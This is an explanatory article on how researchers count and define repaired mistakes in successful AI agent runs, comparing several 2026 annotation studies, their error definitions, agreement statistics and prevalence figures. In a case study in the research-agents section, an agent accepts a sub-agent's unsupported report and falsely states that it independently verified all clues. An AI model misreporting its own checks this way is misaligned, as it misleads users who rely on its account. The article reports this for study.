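# Repaired mistakes inside successful AI agent runs

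## Agent runs, steps and how success is scored

AI agents often make mistakes during a task and correct them before finishing. An agent fixing a bug may edit the wrong file, see a test fail, undo the edit and then change the right file. The wrong edit is a repaired mistake, which means an error that the agent itself later corrected. Most tests of agents are based only on the final result, which doesn't show repaired mistakes, so counting them requires reading the record of the whole run. Several research groups did this in 2025 and 2026, mainly with agents that write software or operate web browsers and desktop programs.

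### How an agent works

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) argue in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that it becomes an agent only when other software gives it at least a memory that persists between calls to the model and tools for acting. For a coding agent, the tools are typically a command line and a way to edit files.

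The software and the model then work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of rounds.

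Repair depends on that added output. If a command fails, the error message is in the prompt when the model produces its next reply, so the next action can be different. Mistakes stay in the prompt too, and a false assumption from the second round is still there at the twentieth. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so when a Codex conversation grows past a set length, the software replaces the accumulated text with a shorter version. On a long task, an agent may therefore be working from a condensed version of its earlier work, which may or may not still contain a given mistake.

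### Trajectories and steps

The full record of one run, with its reasoning, actions and observations in order, is a trajectory. Some researchers say "trace" or "transcript" instead. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write it as

$$\tau = (o_0, (r_1, a_1, o_1), \ldots, (r_T, a_T, o_T))$$

Here $o_0$ is the agent's initial observation, $r_i$ is its reasoning at step $i$, $a_i$ is its action, and $o_i$ is the resulting observation, such as a command's output or a screenshot. The agent samples each action from a probability distribution that depends on the goal and the trajectory so far. The same agent can therefore act differently on the same task, passing one run and failing another, so evaluators usually run each task several times.

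Duan and colleagues include the reasoning term only where the record has it, and records differ. In Codex's records, the model's reasoning appears as a short readable summary next to an encrypted block. A reader sees every command and result but only an outline of the agent's reasons, so a wrong belief that never shows up in the summary or in an action will not be counted.

A step is one turn of the agent, usually one piece of reasoning and one action with its result. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the annotation studies of coding agents, uses this unit and covers 1,794 runs and more than 63,000 steps, or about 35 steps a run. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) divides runs into triples of thought, action and result, which is nearly the same unit. Bolin, however, uses "turn" to mean the whole exchange from the user's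 request to the final message, which may contain hundreds of steps.

How much an agent does in one step affects any figure for errors per step. Agents often chain several shell commands into one action. An agent that does this takes fewer steps than one that issues the commands singly, and has more chances to go wrong in each. Error rates per step from two different set-ups are therefore not directly comparable, even when both studies define "step" the same way.

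### The scaffold

The scaffold is the software around the model. It determines which tools the model has, what goes into the prompt, what the agent may do without permission, and how long a run may last. Gertler and colleagues call it the "harness", and many engineers use the two words interchangeably.

A benchmark score measures the model and the scaffold together. Gertler and colleagues cite a test on 50 mobile-software tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% with one scaffold and 12% with another, though that is only the difference between solving one task and solving six. Zhao and colleagues made a more reliable comparison, running seven models on the same 89 command-line tasks under three scaffolds. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% of its runs under MiniSWE and 40% under Terminus2, and GPT-5 passed 34% under MiniSWE and 45% under OpenHands. Qwen3 Coder's pass rate hardly changed between scaffolds.

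Scaffolds also handle some problems without involving the model. OpenHands resends a request, by default up to four times, when the model's provider refuses it for exceeding a rate limit. LangChain's developer guide *Fault tolerance* recommends that the software retry after temporary faults such as network timeouts, but send bad tool output back to the model, which may be able to recover from it.

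When the scaffold resends a request and it succeeds, the model has neither made a mistake nor repaired one. In practice, the model's recoveries are harder to separate from the scaffold's. Duan and colleagues count an agent's built-in mechanisms for retrying and reflecting as part of its self-recovery, because they treat model and scaffold as one system. That is reasonable for predicting what users will get, but less helpful for judging whether the model would recover inside different software.

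### Outcome grading

The outcome of a run is the state of things when it ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say in its last message that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Outcome grading scores a run only by that final state, or by the final answer if the task is a question.

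In coding, the final state is a set of files, which is graded by running tests. The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from public Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the agent gets the project's code from before the fix and the text of an issue, which is a public report of a bug or missing feature. Its solution is graded with two sets of tests. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set pass on the original code and should still pass afterwards, which helps catch fixes that break something else. The agent sees neither set and succeeds only if every test passes. It can still run the project's existing tests or write its own.

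Terminal-Bench, the source of the tasks that Zhao and colleagues used, is scored in a similar way. Tests check the final state of a small simulated computer, and nothing done along the way earns credit, so each run is recorded only as a pass or a fail. In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made 900 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and had to go through 243 failed attempts by hand because the scores didn't show what had gone wrong.

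One reason to grade this way is that tests are inexpensive to run and produce the same result every time. Anthropic's engineers also found that checking for a particular sequence of tool calls was too rigid, since agents regularly reach a correct result by a route the test's designers had not thought of. Anthropic does suggest grading the transcript as well in some cases, and giving partial credit on tasks with several parts.

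The tests themselves are fallible. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models had not solved consistently, and found material flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks reject correct work, while others have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes.

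### Errors and failures

The study of agent runs needs to distinguish errors from failures. An error is a wrong belief, decision or action at some step, whatever happens later, while a failure is a final outcome that does not meet the task's requirements. Zhao and colleagues define an error as a problematic event at a step and a failure as a final outcome. Duan and colleagues take their definitions from the engineering of dependable systems, where an error is an incorrect state that may lead to failure. Their examples include misread requirements, unsupported assumptions and wrong tool calls, so the two definitions of error cover much the same events.

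Errors and failure can each occur without the other. Duan and colleagues describe an agent searching for flights on an airline's website. At step 3 it selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure city field, and at step 4 it typed the airport code there. Its output at step 5 showed that it had recognised the problem, and by step 8 it had reopened the airline's site and could resume the search. Selecting the address bar was an error whether or not the run ended in failure. Anthropic found the reverse case in Terminal-Bench. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests check only one location, an agent can do everything right and still fail.

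### A run of eight steps

An invented example illustrates these terms. A small program can export its data as a spreadsheet and print reports. According to the issue, exported dates should start with the year, but they start with the month. Dates in printed reports should start with the month, and they do.

| Step | Reasoning | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the code that writes dates. | Search the project for `format_date`. | Two files define a function with that name: `reports/dates.py` and `export/dates.py`. |
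| 2 | The first file is probably the relevant one. | Open `reports/dates.py`. | The function puts the month first. |
| 3 | This must be the bug. | Edit the function to put the year first. | The edit goes through. |
| 4 | Check the fix. | Run the project's own tests and a trial export. | A test of printed reports fails, and the exported dates still start with the month. |
| 5 | The export may use the other file. | Open the code of the export command. | It takes `format_date` from `export/dates.py`. |
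| 6 | The first edit was wrong. | Restore `reports/dates.py`. | The file matches the original again. |
| 7 | Fix the function that the export uses. | Edit `export/dates.py`. | The edit goes through. |
| 8 | Check again. | Run the tests and the trial export. | Every test passes, and the exported dates start with the year. |

The model then sends a closing message without a tool call, and the loop ends. The benchmark runs its hidden tests on the final files. The test for exported dates, which used to fail, now passes, and so do the tests for printed reports, so the run scores a pass.

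Now suppose a second agent first searches for the function the export command uses, then reads the right file, makes the change and runs the tests, finishing in four steps. Its final files are identical to the first agent's and it also passes, so the two runs can't be told apart by their scores. The number of steps differs, but it is a poor guide to whether an agent made mistakes, because a cautious agent could easily spend eight steps reading code without making any.

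Without the revert at step 6, the first edit would still be in the final files, and printed reports would have their dates in the wrong format. The hidden tests would catch this if one of them covered printed reports, but otherwise the run would pass with a new bug. Repair is therefore only one of several ways an error can end, and the score does not reliably distinguish between them.

Successful runs like the first agent's seem to be fairly common. Zhao and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of the successful runs they studied. But such figures depend on what annotators count as an error. In the example, one reader might record a single error at step 3, where the agent changed the wrong file, while another might also count the guess at step 2.

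Repaired mistakes also distort a common estimate of an agent's success rate, which multiplies together the chances of getting each step right. Suppose an agent makes an error at one step in eight, errors are independent, and any error ruins the run. Its chance of completing eight steps is then $(7/8)^8$, or about 34%. The first agent had that same error rate, if step 3 was its only error, and it still passed. If agents repair many of their errors, the calculation underestimates their success rate by an amount that depends on how many errors they repair and how quickly.

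The hardest question is whether a run like this shows an ability to recover. The agent chose to run a trial export and went back to undo its first edit, but recovery was also made easier by a test that happened to be in the project and failed at once, and by the fact that restoring a file takes a single command. One pass on this task doesn't show whether the same agent would have done just as well or failed badly if there had been no such test and its first edit had deleted data instead of reordering a date.

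## What counts as a repaired mistake

Counting repaired mistakes requires a rule for recognising an error and another for deciding whether the agent has fixed it. Research groups in 2026 wrote different rules for both, so the same successful run can contain a repaired mistake under one group's rules and no errors under another's.

### How an error can end

The table lists five things that can happen to an error. The examples are variations on the date-format task, in which the bug is in `export/dates.py` but the agent first edits `reports/dates.py`.

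| Fate | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired | The agent corrects the error, and the trajectory shows that the correction worked. | The agent restores the first file, fixes the right one and sees every test pass. |
| Repaired at high cost | The agent corrects the error, but only after much of the run has gone by. | The agent spends 60 of its 100 steps adjusting the wrong file before it opens the right one. |
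| Resolved without recognition | The error stops mattering as the agent carries on, with no sign that the agent noticed it. | The agent downloads a fresh copy of the project for another reason, which removes the wrong edit. |
| Dormant | The agent never corrects the error, but nothing later depends on it. | The agent writes that the project has three date tests when it has four, and never uses the number. |
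| Persistent | The agent never corrects the error, and it affects later steps or the final state. | The wrong edit stays in the final files, and printed reports change format. |

A persistent error is one that the agent did not repair before the run ended, though a repair may have been possible. Zhao and colleagues likewise note that they saw no recovery from the errors they call unrecoverable, but do not know that recovery was impossible. A limit on the number of steps will therefore cause some errors to count as persistent that the agent would have repaired given more steps.

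The term "resolution without recognition" comes from Duan and colleagues, who record two points for each error. Recognition is the earliest step at which the agent acknowledges the error or does something clearly aimed at correcting it. Recovery is the step at which the error is gone. About a quarter of the recovered errors in their dataset, ReInBench, have no visible recognition point. Some of those agents may still have noticed the error, since many records contain only part of a model's reasoning. Whether the agent noticed makes no difference to the outcome of the task, but an error that disappears by accident is little evidence that the agent can find its own mistakes, so these cases are worth keeping apart from ordinary repairs.

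### Evidence that a repair worked

For each error, Duan and colleagues write down an observable state that would show the error, or the obstacle it created, is gone. Recovery happens at the earliest step where the agent's observations match that state. The agent can recover by undoing the error or by finding another valid way to the goal. An agent that damages a spreadsheet and then completes the task from an intact copy has recovered, even if the damaged file is still there.

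The paper counts a series of failed attempts to fix something as one error. If the agent fixes the problem and it comes back, that counts as a new error. An agent that needs five attempts therefore has one error and one repair. Counting each failed attempt separately would have produced a much lower repair rate for the same episode.

In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) tie repair more closely to the original mistake. They built software to find the step responsible for a failed run, and as groundwork they had three people annotate the errors in 50 failed runs. They define an error as a wrong commitment that conflicts with something the annotator can point to, such as an instruction in the task, an earlier observation, or another statement in the same step. The error counts as repaired only if a later step returns to whatever the commitment conflicted with and replaces the commitment,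 for instance by meeting the constraint that the agent had violated or by retracting a false claim. The annotator has to cite that step. Working around a problem without going back to it could therefore count as a repair under Duan and colleagues' test but not under this one.

Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) set the most explicit standard of proof in *ReTerm*, where they trained a command-line agent to recover from its own failures. They instructed the model that labelled recoveries to use "recovered" only when the trajectory shows the error, the corrective action, and later evidence that the correction worked. The agent's own statement that it has fixed the problem is not enough. They checked the model's labels by hand.

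Task success does not determine whether a mistake counts as repaired. A run can pass with an error still in place, so a study of successful runs that inferred repair from the pass would credit the agent with a correction it never made. An agent can also repair one error and then fail the task because of another.

Xie and colleagues' scheme, however, has no suitable label for a run that passes with a known bug in it. The scheme defines an unresolved error as one that contributed to failure, so a successful run cannot be labelled "unresolved", and the remaining labels, "no error" and "uncertain", do not fit either. The scheme also gives each run only one label for each of five kinds of error (planning, tool use, implementation, verification and resource management). If an agent makes three planning errors and repairs two, but the third contributes to the run's failure, planning as a whole is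 labelled "unresolved". A recovery rate computed from these labels therefore does not measure the share of individual errors that agents repair.

### When a repair costs too much

Qi and colleagues' software sorts errors into four states based on whether the agent resolved the error and whether the error affected the end of the run. In a "clean resolution", the agent resolved the error and it did not affect the end of the run. In a "costly resolution", the agent resolved the error, but only after using more than half of the run. An uncorrected error is "manifest active" if it caused an irreversible change or shows up in later steps or the final state, and "latent active" if it did neither. Manifest active and latent active errors correspond to persistent and dormant errors, respectively.

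The threshold of half the run is a judgement by Qi and colleagues, who chose it because a longer delay mostly leaves too little budget for recovery. A short script applies it by comparing the distance between the error and its repair with the length of the run. The result can depend on small choices, such as which step counts as the repair. In the eight-step example, the agent makes the wrong edit at step 3 and undoes it at step 6, a distance of three steps or 37.5% of the run, so the repair is clean. If the repair is complete only when the tests pass at step 8, the distance is five steps or 62.5%, and the repair is costly.

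The number of steps between a mistake and its repair also differs from the effort the repair took. Suppose an agent makes a slip at step 5 of a 100-step run, does 60 steps of useful, unrelated work, and then corrects the slip in one step. The script would classify that slip as costly. The threshold makes more sense for its original purpose of picking out errors that could explain why a run failed. In a successful run, the agent evidently had enough budget left to finish, so a late repair matters only for how much of the budget the run used.

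The four states don't cover a mistake that an agent has corrected as far as it can but that has done lasting damage. For example, an agent might email the wrong customer, realise it, and write to the right one. The first customer still has the email, so calling this a clean resolution would be misleading, but the agent is no longer acting on the error either. For agents that send messages or spend money, annotators would need to record the correction and the lasting damage separately.

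### Errors, exploration and wasted steps

An agent new to a project has to explore it, so some searches will find nothing and some files it opens will be irrelevant. If every such step counted as an error, almost no long run would be a success without errors.

*CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used two labels for unhelpful steps in coding runs that passed all tests. A redundant step adds nothing to earlier steps, as when an agent rereads a file or applies the same change twice. A trial-and-error step produces a result that the agent later reverts or replaces. The paper's example, an incorrect change that the agent overwrites with the correct one, is a repaired mistake. But the label would also apply when an agent deliberately tries a setting, measures the effect and changes it back. A count of trial-and-error steps is therefore likely to overstate the number of repaired mistakes.

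A three-way label handles exploration better. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), annotators labeled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by agents that search the web, call software functions and serve simulated customers. A step gets +1 if it is correct and moves the task forward, 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Trying a web address that should have worked but returns an error page gets 0, because the agent could not have known it would fail. Repeating a failed action without changing the approach gets −1. Identifying and correcting an earlier error gets +1.

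Fan and colleagues also label a step −1 if it depends on an earlier mistake, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to a part of the task that the mistake does not affect. One wrong assumption that an agent relies on for six steps therefore produces at least six −1 labels. The share of incorrect steps in their data reflects how long mistakes last as well as how often agents make them, so it should not be used as the chance of a new error at each step.

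Qi and colleagues' software distinguishes exploration from error differently. It first flags anything that looks wrong, then a second check tests whether the agent had committed to it. A commitment counts only if the agent acted on the wrong belief, or stated it without hedging, when the evidence against it was already visible. If the agent did something wrong before that evidence appeared, the error starts only when the agent persists after seeing it. If the agent never persists, the software treats the original step as exploration and drops it.

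This is fair to the agent, but it removes many of the quickest repairs. In the date-format example, one could argue that the run contains no error, because the agent had no clear evidence against its first edit until the trial export at step 4 and changed course immediately afterwards. (The software never treats a conflict with the task's instructions as exploration, so an annotator who thought the issue itself ruled out the edit would still count it as an error.) An agent that reacts promptly to evidence would then have fewer recorded errors and repairs, and the remaining repairs would be slower than average.

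The groups also treat doubtful steps differently. Li and colleagues told annotators to mark an ambiguous step as incorrect and note the ambiguity. In their manual study, Qi and colleagues counted a step as an error only if all three annotators marked it independently and cited evidence.

### Four hard cases

The agent that typed an airport code into the browser's address bar made an error under all of these definitions, but they differ on when it was repaired. Duan and colleagues place the repair at step 8, when the agent reopens the airline's site. Under Qi and colleagues' rule, the agent would probably have to return to the departure field, and Xie and colleagues would want a later observation confirming that the code was in the right place. Fan and colleagues would give −1 to both the wrong selection and the typing that followed, so one mistake would count as two incorrect steps.

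Duan and colleagues describe a hypothetical shopping agent that already knows that one product is over budget and another meets every requirement. It keeps switching between the two pages, learns nothing new, and then picks the right product without mentioning the loop. They count this as an error that the agent recovered from without recognising it. Li and colleagues' definitions would class the extra page visits as redundant steps, which need not involve a mistake. The case also fits Qi and colleagues' definition poorly, because the agent made no false claim to retract. Fan and colleagues' labels could support either answer, since the visits were redundant but did not exactly fail. They list this boundary among the things that models get wrong when labelling steps, noting that similar-looking behaviour can be acceptable exploration, wasteful repetition or a necessary exhaustive search.

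It seems reasonable to call the loop an error once the agent has all the information it needs, because further visits delay the task. But the end of the loop is weak evidence that the agent can recover, because nothing in the record shows why it stopped on that visit and not ten visits later.

Qi and colleagues describe an agent that miscounts four search results as two, but no later decision uses the number. They call this mistake dormant and require the annotator to explain why nothing depended on it. Fan and colleagues' instructions for models that label steps allow a 0 for a wrong statement that nothing later relies on. Duan and colleagues have only two outcomes, recovered and not recovered. If they counted the miscount as an error, it would be labeled not recovered and lower the agent's repair rate, even though the agent had little reason to fix it.

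Judging whether an error is dormant also requires hindsight, because you have to read the later steps to know whether they rely on the erroneous statement. Yet Fan and colleagues instruct the model to judge each step only on the information available at the time. It would be better to record the error when it occurs and separately record what became of it, as Qi and colleagues do in their manual study.

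Before fixing a bug, an agent may write a test that it expects to fail, to confirm that it has reproduced the problem. When the test fails as expected, there is no mistake to repair. Trying three settings to see which works is similar. Xie and colleagues exclude routine exploration, and Fan and colleagues use a neutral label largely for such steps. The agent does make a mistake if it repeats an attempt without changing anything or misreads the result. A planned experiment and a failed fix can involve the same commands and output, so annotators can tell them apart only by the agent's reasoning, which some records leave out.

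### How far annotators agree

Raw agreement between annotators can be misleading because some of it comes from chance. Suppose two people each mark 10% of steps as errors at random. They will still agree on 82% of steps, since $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. The statistic kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the annotators use each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators, while Fleiss' kappa extends to three or more by averaging agreement over pairs of annotators. The labels can be wrong even when kappa is high, since annotators can share a misunderstanding.

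Fan and colleagues report 89.1% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.767 over all their steps, which implies that chance would have produced about 53% agreement. The annotators could see official solutions and labels from three models. When a separate group relabelled 100 runs without seeing the models' labels, it matched the original labels on 84% of steps. This is a fairly small drop from 89.1%, so the models' labels probably did not determine the result.

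Qi and colleagues found much less agreement. Fleiss' kappa was 0.538 for deciding which steps contained errors, even though their annotators had trained together and had to cite evidence for every error. It was only 0.378 for deciding whether an error was repaired, persistent or dormant. The second figure is more worrying for the study of repair, because a repair rate depends on that decision. They write that they kept a label only when all three annotators agreed, yet all 331 errors in that part of the study have a published label. With a kappa of 0.378, the annotators can't have agreed on all of them at first, so they must have settled some cases another way.

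The same group reports far higher agreement on which single step caused a run to fail, with a kappa of 0.91 for customer-service tasks and 0.67 for long coding tasks. Finding the decisive mistake may well be easier than listing every mistake, but the comparison overstates the difference. The annotators knew exactly how each run had failed and could see three models' suggestions. Qi and colleagues also dropped 24 of the 110 coding runs because no two annotators had chosen the same step. Pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time on the remaining 86 runs. Counting the dropped runs as complete disagreement lowers this to about 52%. With around 120 steps to choose from, chance agreement is close to zero, so kappa would also be about 0.52, slightly below the 0.538 for identifying errors.

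Other evidence on agreement is more limited. Li and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 for the decisive step in failed runs, but none for the redundant and trial-and-error labels in successful ones. Duan and colleagues had three researchers check every label that two models had drafted, but published no kappa. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, two readers agreed in 21 of 24 cases on whether the agent had recovered. Of the kappas above, only Fan and colleagues' covers successful runs, and it combines them with failed ones.

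### How the definition moves the count

Disagreement on this scale means that the rule for combining annotators' judgements can change a result as much as the agents' behaviour does. By requiring all three annotators to agree, Qi and colleagues arrived at 381 errors in 1,373 steps, or 28%. It is possible to estimate what a looser rule would have given. With three annotators and two labels, Fleiss' kappa reduces to

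$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{s}{3p(1-p)}$$

where $s$ is the share of steps on which the annotators were split and $p$ is the average share that each marked as errors. If the kappa of 0.538 covers all 1,373 steps, and all three annotators marked 28% of them, then $s$ must be between 33% and 35%. Counting every step that at least one annotator marked would have put the error share a little above 60%, more than double the published figure.

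The share of steps counted as mistakes also depends on how neutral steps are treated. On one set of function-calling tasks, Fan and colleagues' annotators labelled 3.8% of the steps in successful runs as incorrect and 4.3% as neutral. Counting every neutral step as a mistake would more than double the share, to 8.1%. On their simpler question-answering tasks, it would raise the share only from 14.0% to 17.7%.

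The effect on a repair rate is harder to predict, because including small slips that agents fix at once would raise the rate, while including harmless errors that they never fix would lower it.

The measured share of runs with at least one error is especially sensitive to doubtful labels, because a single one can change the status of a whole run. Suppose an annotator wrongly marks one correct step in a hundred as an error, independently each time. In a flawless run of 35 steps, the average length in Zhao and colleagues' study, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{35}$, or about 30%. The same false alarms would add at most one percentage point to the share of steps with errors.

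## How many successful runs contain mistakes

Three large annotation studies from 2026 found at least one mistake in 71%, 37% and about 30% of successful runs. All three included GPT-5 and other models from 2025, so the spread is unlikely to come from large differences between the models. Much of it comes from what each research group counted. For example, the 71% includes mistakes that the agents corrected, while the 37% mostly excludes them.

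### Coding agents on Terminal-Bench

The 71% comes from Zhao and colleagues, who ran seven models under three scaffolds on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, such as setting up a shared folder with particular access rights or building a website inside an existing code repository. They collected 3,843 runs and kept the 1,794 that were complete and valid, dropping runs that had timed out, among others. Of the runs they kept, 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. Claude models drafted the annotations, and human annotators checked and settled every label.

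About 430 of the 610 successful runs (71%) recovered from at least one error, and the other 29% had no observable mistake. If the runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 3.6 percentage points either way. The real margin is probably wider because runs on the same task tend to resemble each other.

These two shares add up to 100%, so every successful run with an error is counted as having recovered from one. None is counted as having only dormant or persistent errors. Either no such run occurred among the 610, which seems unlikely, or Zhao and colleagues treated the pass itself as evidence of recovery. The 71% is most safely read as the share of successful runs with any observed error. The share with a correction that demonstrably worked is probably somewhat lower.

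The reliability of the 71% is also hard to judge. Zhao and colleagues describe double annotation for the failed runs, with two of four annotators independently labelling each one. The annotators agreed closely on the root cause of the failure, with a kappa of 0.83. A version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was at least 0.94 for three points in time: the decisive error, the step after which the run could no longer recover, and the first visible sign of failure. A successful run has no cause of failure and none of these points, so the kappas don't show how well two annotators would agree on whether a successful run contains an error.

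Even a few false alarms would inflate the measured share of successful runs that contain mistakes. Failed runs averaged 42 steps, which leaves an average of about 22 for the successful ones. At that length, if annotators wrongly flagged one correct step in a hundred, a true share of 64% would be measured as 71%. Errors that annotators missed would lower the measured share.

Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, and failed ones took a median of 12. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents should limit how long they spend on a repair and reconsider their diagnosis if the repair is taking too long. This is sensible advice, but the comparison slightly overstates the case against long repairs. A successful recovery ends when the fix works, while a failed one can go on until the run ends, so some of the gap could appear even if all the attempts had looked equally promising at the start.

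Zhao and colleagues also recorded whether agents reacted to error signals, such as an error message from a command. These signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed runs. The agent responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. The 92% must be a share of only the successful runs with a signal, because just 74% of successful runs had one. If so, the agent received a signal and acted on it in about 68% of all successful runs.

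Timing accounts for some of the difference between 92% and 37%. In a successful run, recovery never becomes impossible, so a response at any step counts. In the failed runs, recovery became impossible a median of one step after the decisive error, but the first visible sign of failure typically came around ten steps after it. Many of those agents would have seen no sign of failure while they could still recover.

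### Research agents with correct answers

The 37% comes from a different kind of work, in which agents answer difficult questions by searching the web, reading sources and combining what they find. For *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 under two scaffolds on 465 questions, which gave 2,790 runs. They selected 1,000 of these for a benchmark called TELBench, but their figures on how common errors are cover all 2,790.

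They divided each run into spans, which are stretches of consecutive steps with one local purpose, such as finding candidates or checking a source. Two language models proposed possible errors, and two human experts checked the proposals against the record, changing or adding labels where necessary. At least one span was labeled an error in 36.9% of successful runs and 97.3% of failed runs. Altogether, 1,890 runs contained an error, which implies that about 1,365 runs succeeded and that roughly 500 of those contained an error.

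Zhao and colleagues count a span as an error if the agent commits to a wrong or unsupported claim, or builds on one, and the claim affects the route to the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and recovered mistakes do not count by themselves. An agent that picks the wrong candidate, notices and switches to the right one could therefore have a run with no counted errors. The 36.9% mostly consists of runs that reached the correct answer with a bad claim still in place.

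Wang and colleagues interpret their 36.9% figure more broadly, saying it shows that agents can recover from local mistakes or reach the correct answer despite unsupported claims along the way. The claim about unsupported claims fits their labelling rule well, but the claim about recovery fits only in part. A wrong candidate that steered the search for several spans might still be labelled even if the agent dropped it later, but the rule excludes the ordinary case of a mistake that the agent soon corrected. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how often successful research agents repair their mistakes.

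The same dataset might support a better estimate. Each span also has a label for what the agent was doing, and one of the eight labels covers checking its own work, changing route and withdrawing a candidate. Counting the successful runs that contain a span with this label would come closer to counting repairs, although an agent can check its work without having made a mistake.

In one of the paper's case studies, the main agent reached the correct answer but left an error uncorrected. It had to find the title of an essay that a history PhD candidate wrote in 2008 about a 19th-century war. One clue was that the author had given seven invited talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. The main agent passed the search to a second agent, which reported that the historian Alexis Peri matched and listed seven talks. The record contains no searches by the second agent, and several of the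 listed talks were not clearly about the siege. The main agent accepted the report, wrote that it had independently verified all the clues, and correctly gave the title of an essay on the Crimean War.

The annotators marked three spans as errors: the second agent's report, the main agent's acceptance of it, and the final claim of verification. The agents repaired none of them. A grader that compares titles gives the run full marks, but a user who trusted the claim of verification would be misled. The second agent may have done a search that the log failed to capture, in which case the main agent's claim to have checked everything itself would be the clearer error.

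Knowing the outcome may also have affected the labels. The annotators could see the correct answer, and someone who knows that a run failed has more reason to keep looking for an error than someone who knows it succeeded. Models seem to have a similar weakness. When Wang and colleagues asked models to find the errors in the Leningrad run, many of those given a simple prompt found none, apparently because the final answer was correct. If the human experts also missed errors for this reason, the true share of successful runs with an error is above 36.9%.

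### A stricter definition on similar tasks

The two studies differ in so many ways that the effect of the definition is hard to isolate. A third study makes this easier because most of its runs come from Terminal-Bench. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,851 runs on Terminal-Bench, 565 on SWE-bench tasks and 102 on the analysis of biological data. Its Terminal-Bench runs used two of Zhao and colleagues' three scaffolds and five of the same model families.

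Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error only if it meets three conditions. The agent must commit to a decision, which excludes merely reading a file. The decision must be wrong on the evidence available at the time, and it must lead the task away from any path that could still solve it. They explicitly allow a later step to offset an error, which the last condition would rule out if taken literally. They presumably mean that the agent's current course no longer leads to a solution.

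The annotators found a mistake in 1,122 of the 2,518 runs, and 343 of those runs still solved the task. Another 588 runs failed without a single mistake that they could point to. The remaining 808 runs solved the task with no mistake, so about 30% of the 1,151 successful runs contained one. That is less than half of Zhao and colleagues' 71%.

The stricter definition probably explains much of the difference. If an agent mistypes a command, sees it fail and types it again, Rahman and colleagues don't count the slip because it never threatens the task. Zhao and colleagues count any problematic event at a step, which could well include it. The comparison isn't exact, since the 30% pools three kinds of task, but almost three-quarters of the runs are from Terminal-Bench.

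Failed runs show the same sensitivity. Zhao and colleagues identified a decisive error in each of their 1,184 failed runs, but Rahman and colleagues found none in 43% of theirs and describe those failures as building up gradually. An annotator who must name a decisive error will usually pick one, even when several weak decisions contributed about equally.

The labels behind the 30% are easier to assess than those behind the 71%. Two annotators independently read every run, and their agreement on whether it contained a mistake had a kappa of 0.77. However, Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered whenever it solved the task after a mistake. Some of the 343 agents may have corrected nothing and succeeded because the mistake didn't matter. The share of successes in which the agent corrected a mistake could therefore be well below 30%.

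### Why the percentages cannot be averaged or ranked

| | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Command line | Research questions | Mostly command line and bug fixing |
| Unit | Step | Span of several steps | Step |
| What counts | Any problematic event | A bad claim that affects the answer, unless recovered | A wrong decision that leads away from a solution |
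| Successful runs with an error | 71% | 36.9% | About 30% |
| Failed runs with an error | 100% | 97.3% | 57% |

Zhao and colleagues' 71% mainly covers errors that agents got past, while Wang and colleagues' 36.9% mainly covers errors that agents left in place, so the average of the two has no useful meaning. One run can contain both kinds of error. If 71% of a single set of successful runs had a repaired mistake and 36.9% had an uncorrected one, the share with at least one of the two would be between 71% and 100%, depending on how much the groups overlap.

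Ranking the figures would be just as misleading, because a count of spans can miss repairs that a count of steps would show. Wang and colleagues group retries and rewritten searches with the same local goal into one span, so a span counted as correct can contain both a mistake and its correction. The figures therefore don't establish that coding agents go wrong about twice as often as research agents before succeeding.

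The share of spans with errors, which was 6.3% in successful runs and 17.4% in failed ones, also depends on how a run is divided into spans. Errors made up 2.9% of the spans in which agents searched for information, 60.5% of those in which they decided between candidates, and 51.8% of those in which they wrote the final answer. An agent that divides its searching into more spans would therefore have a lower share of error spans without making fewer mistakes.

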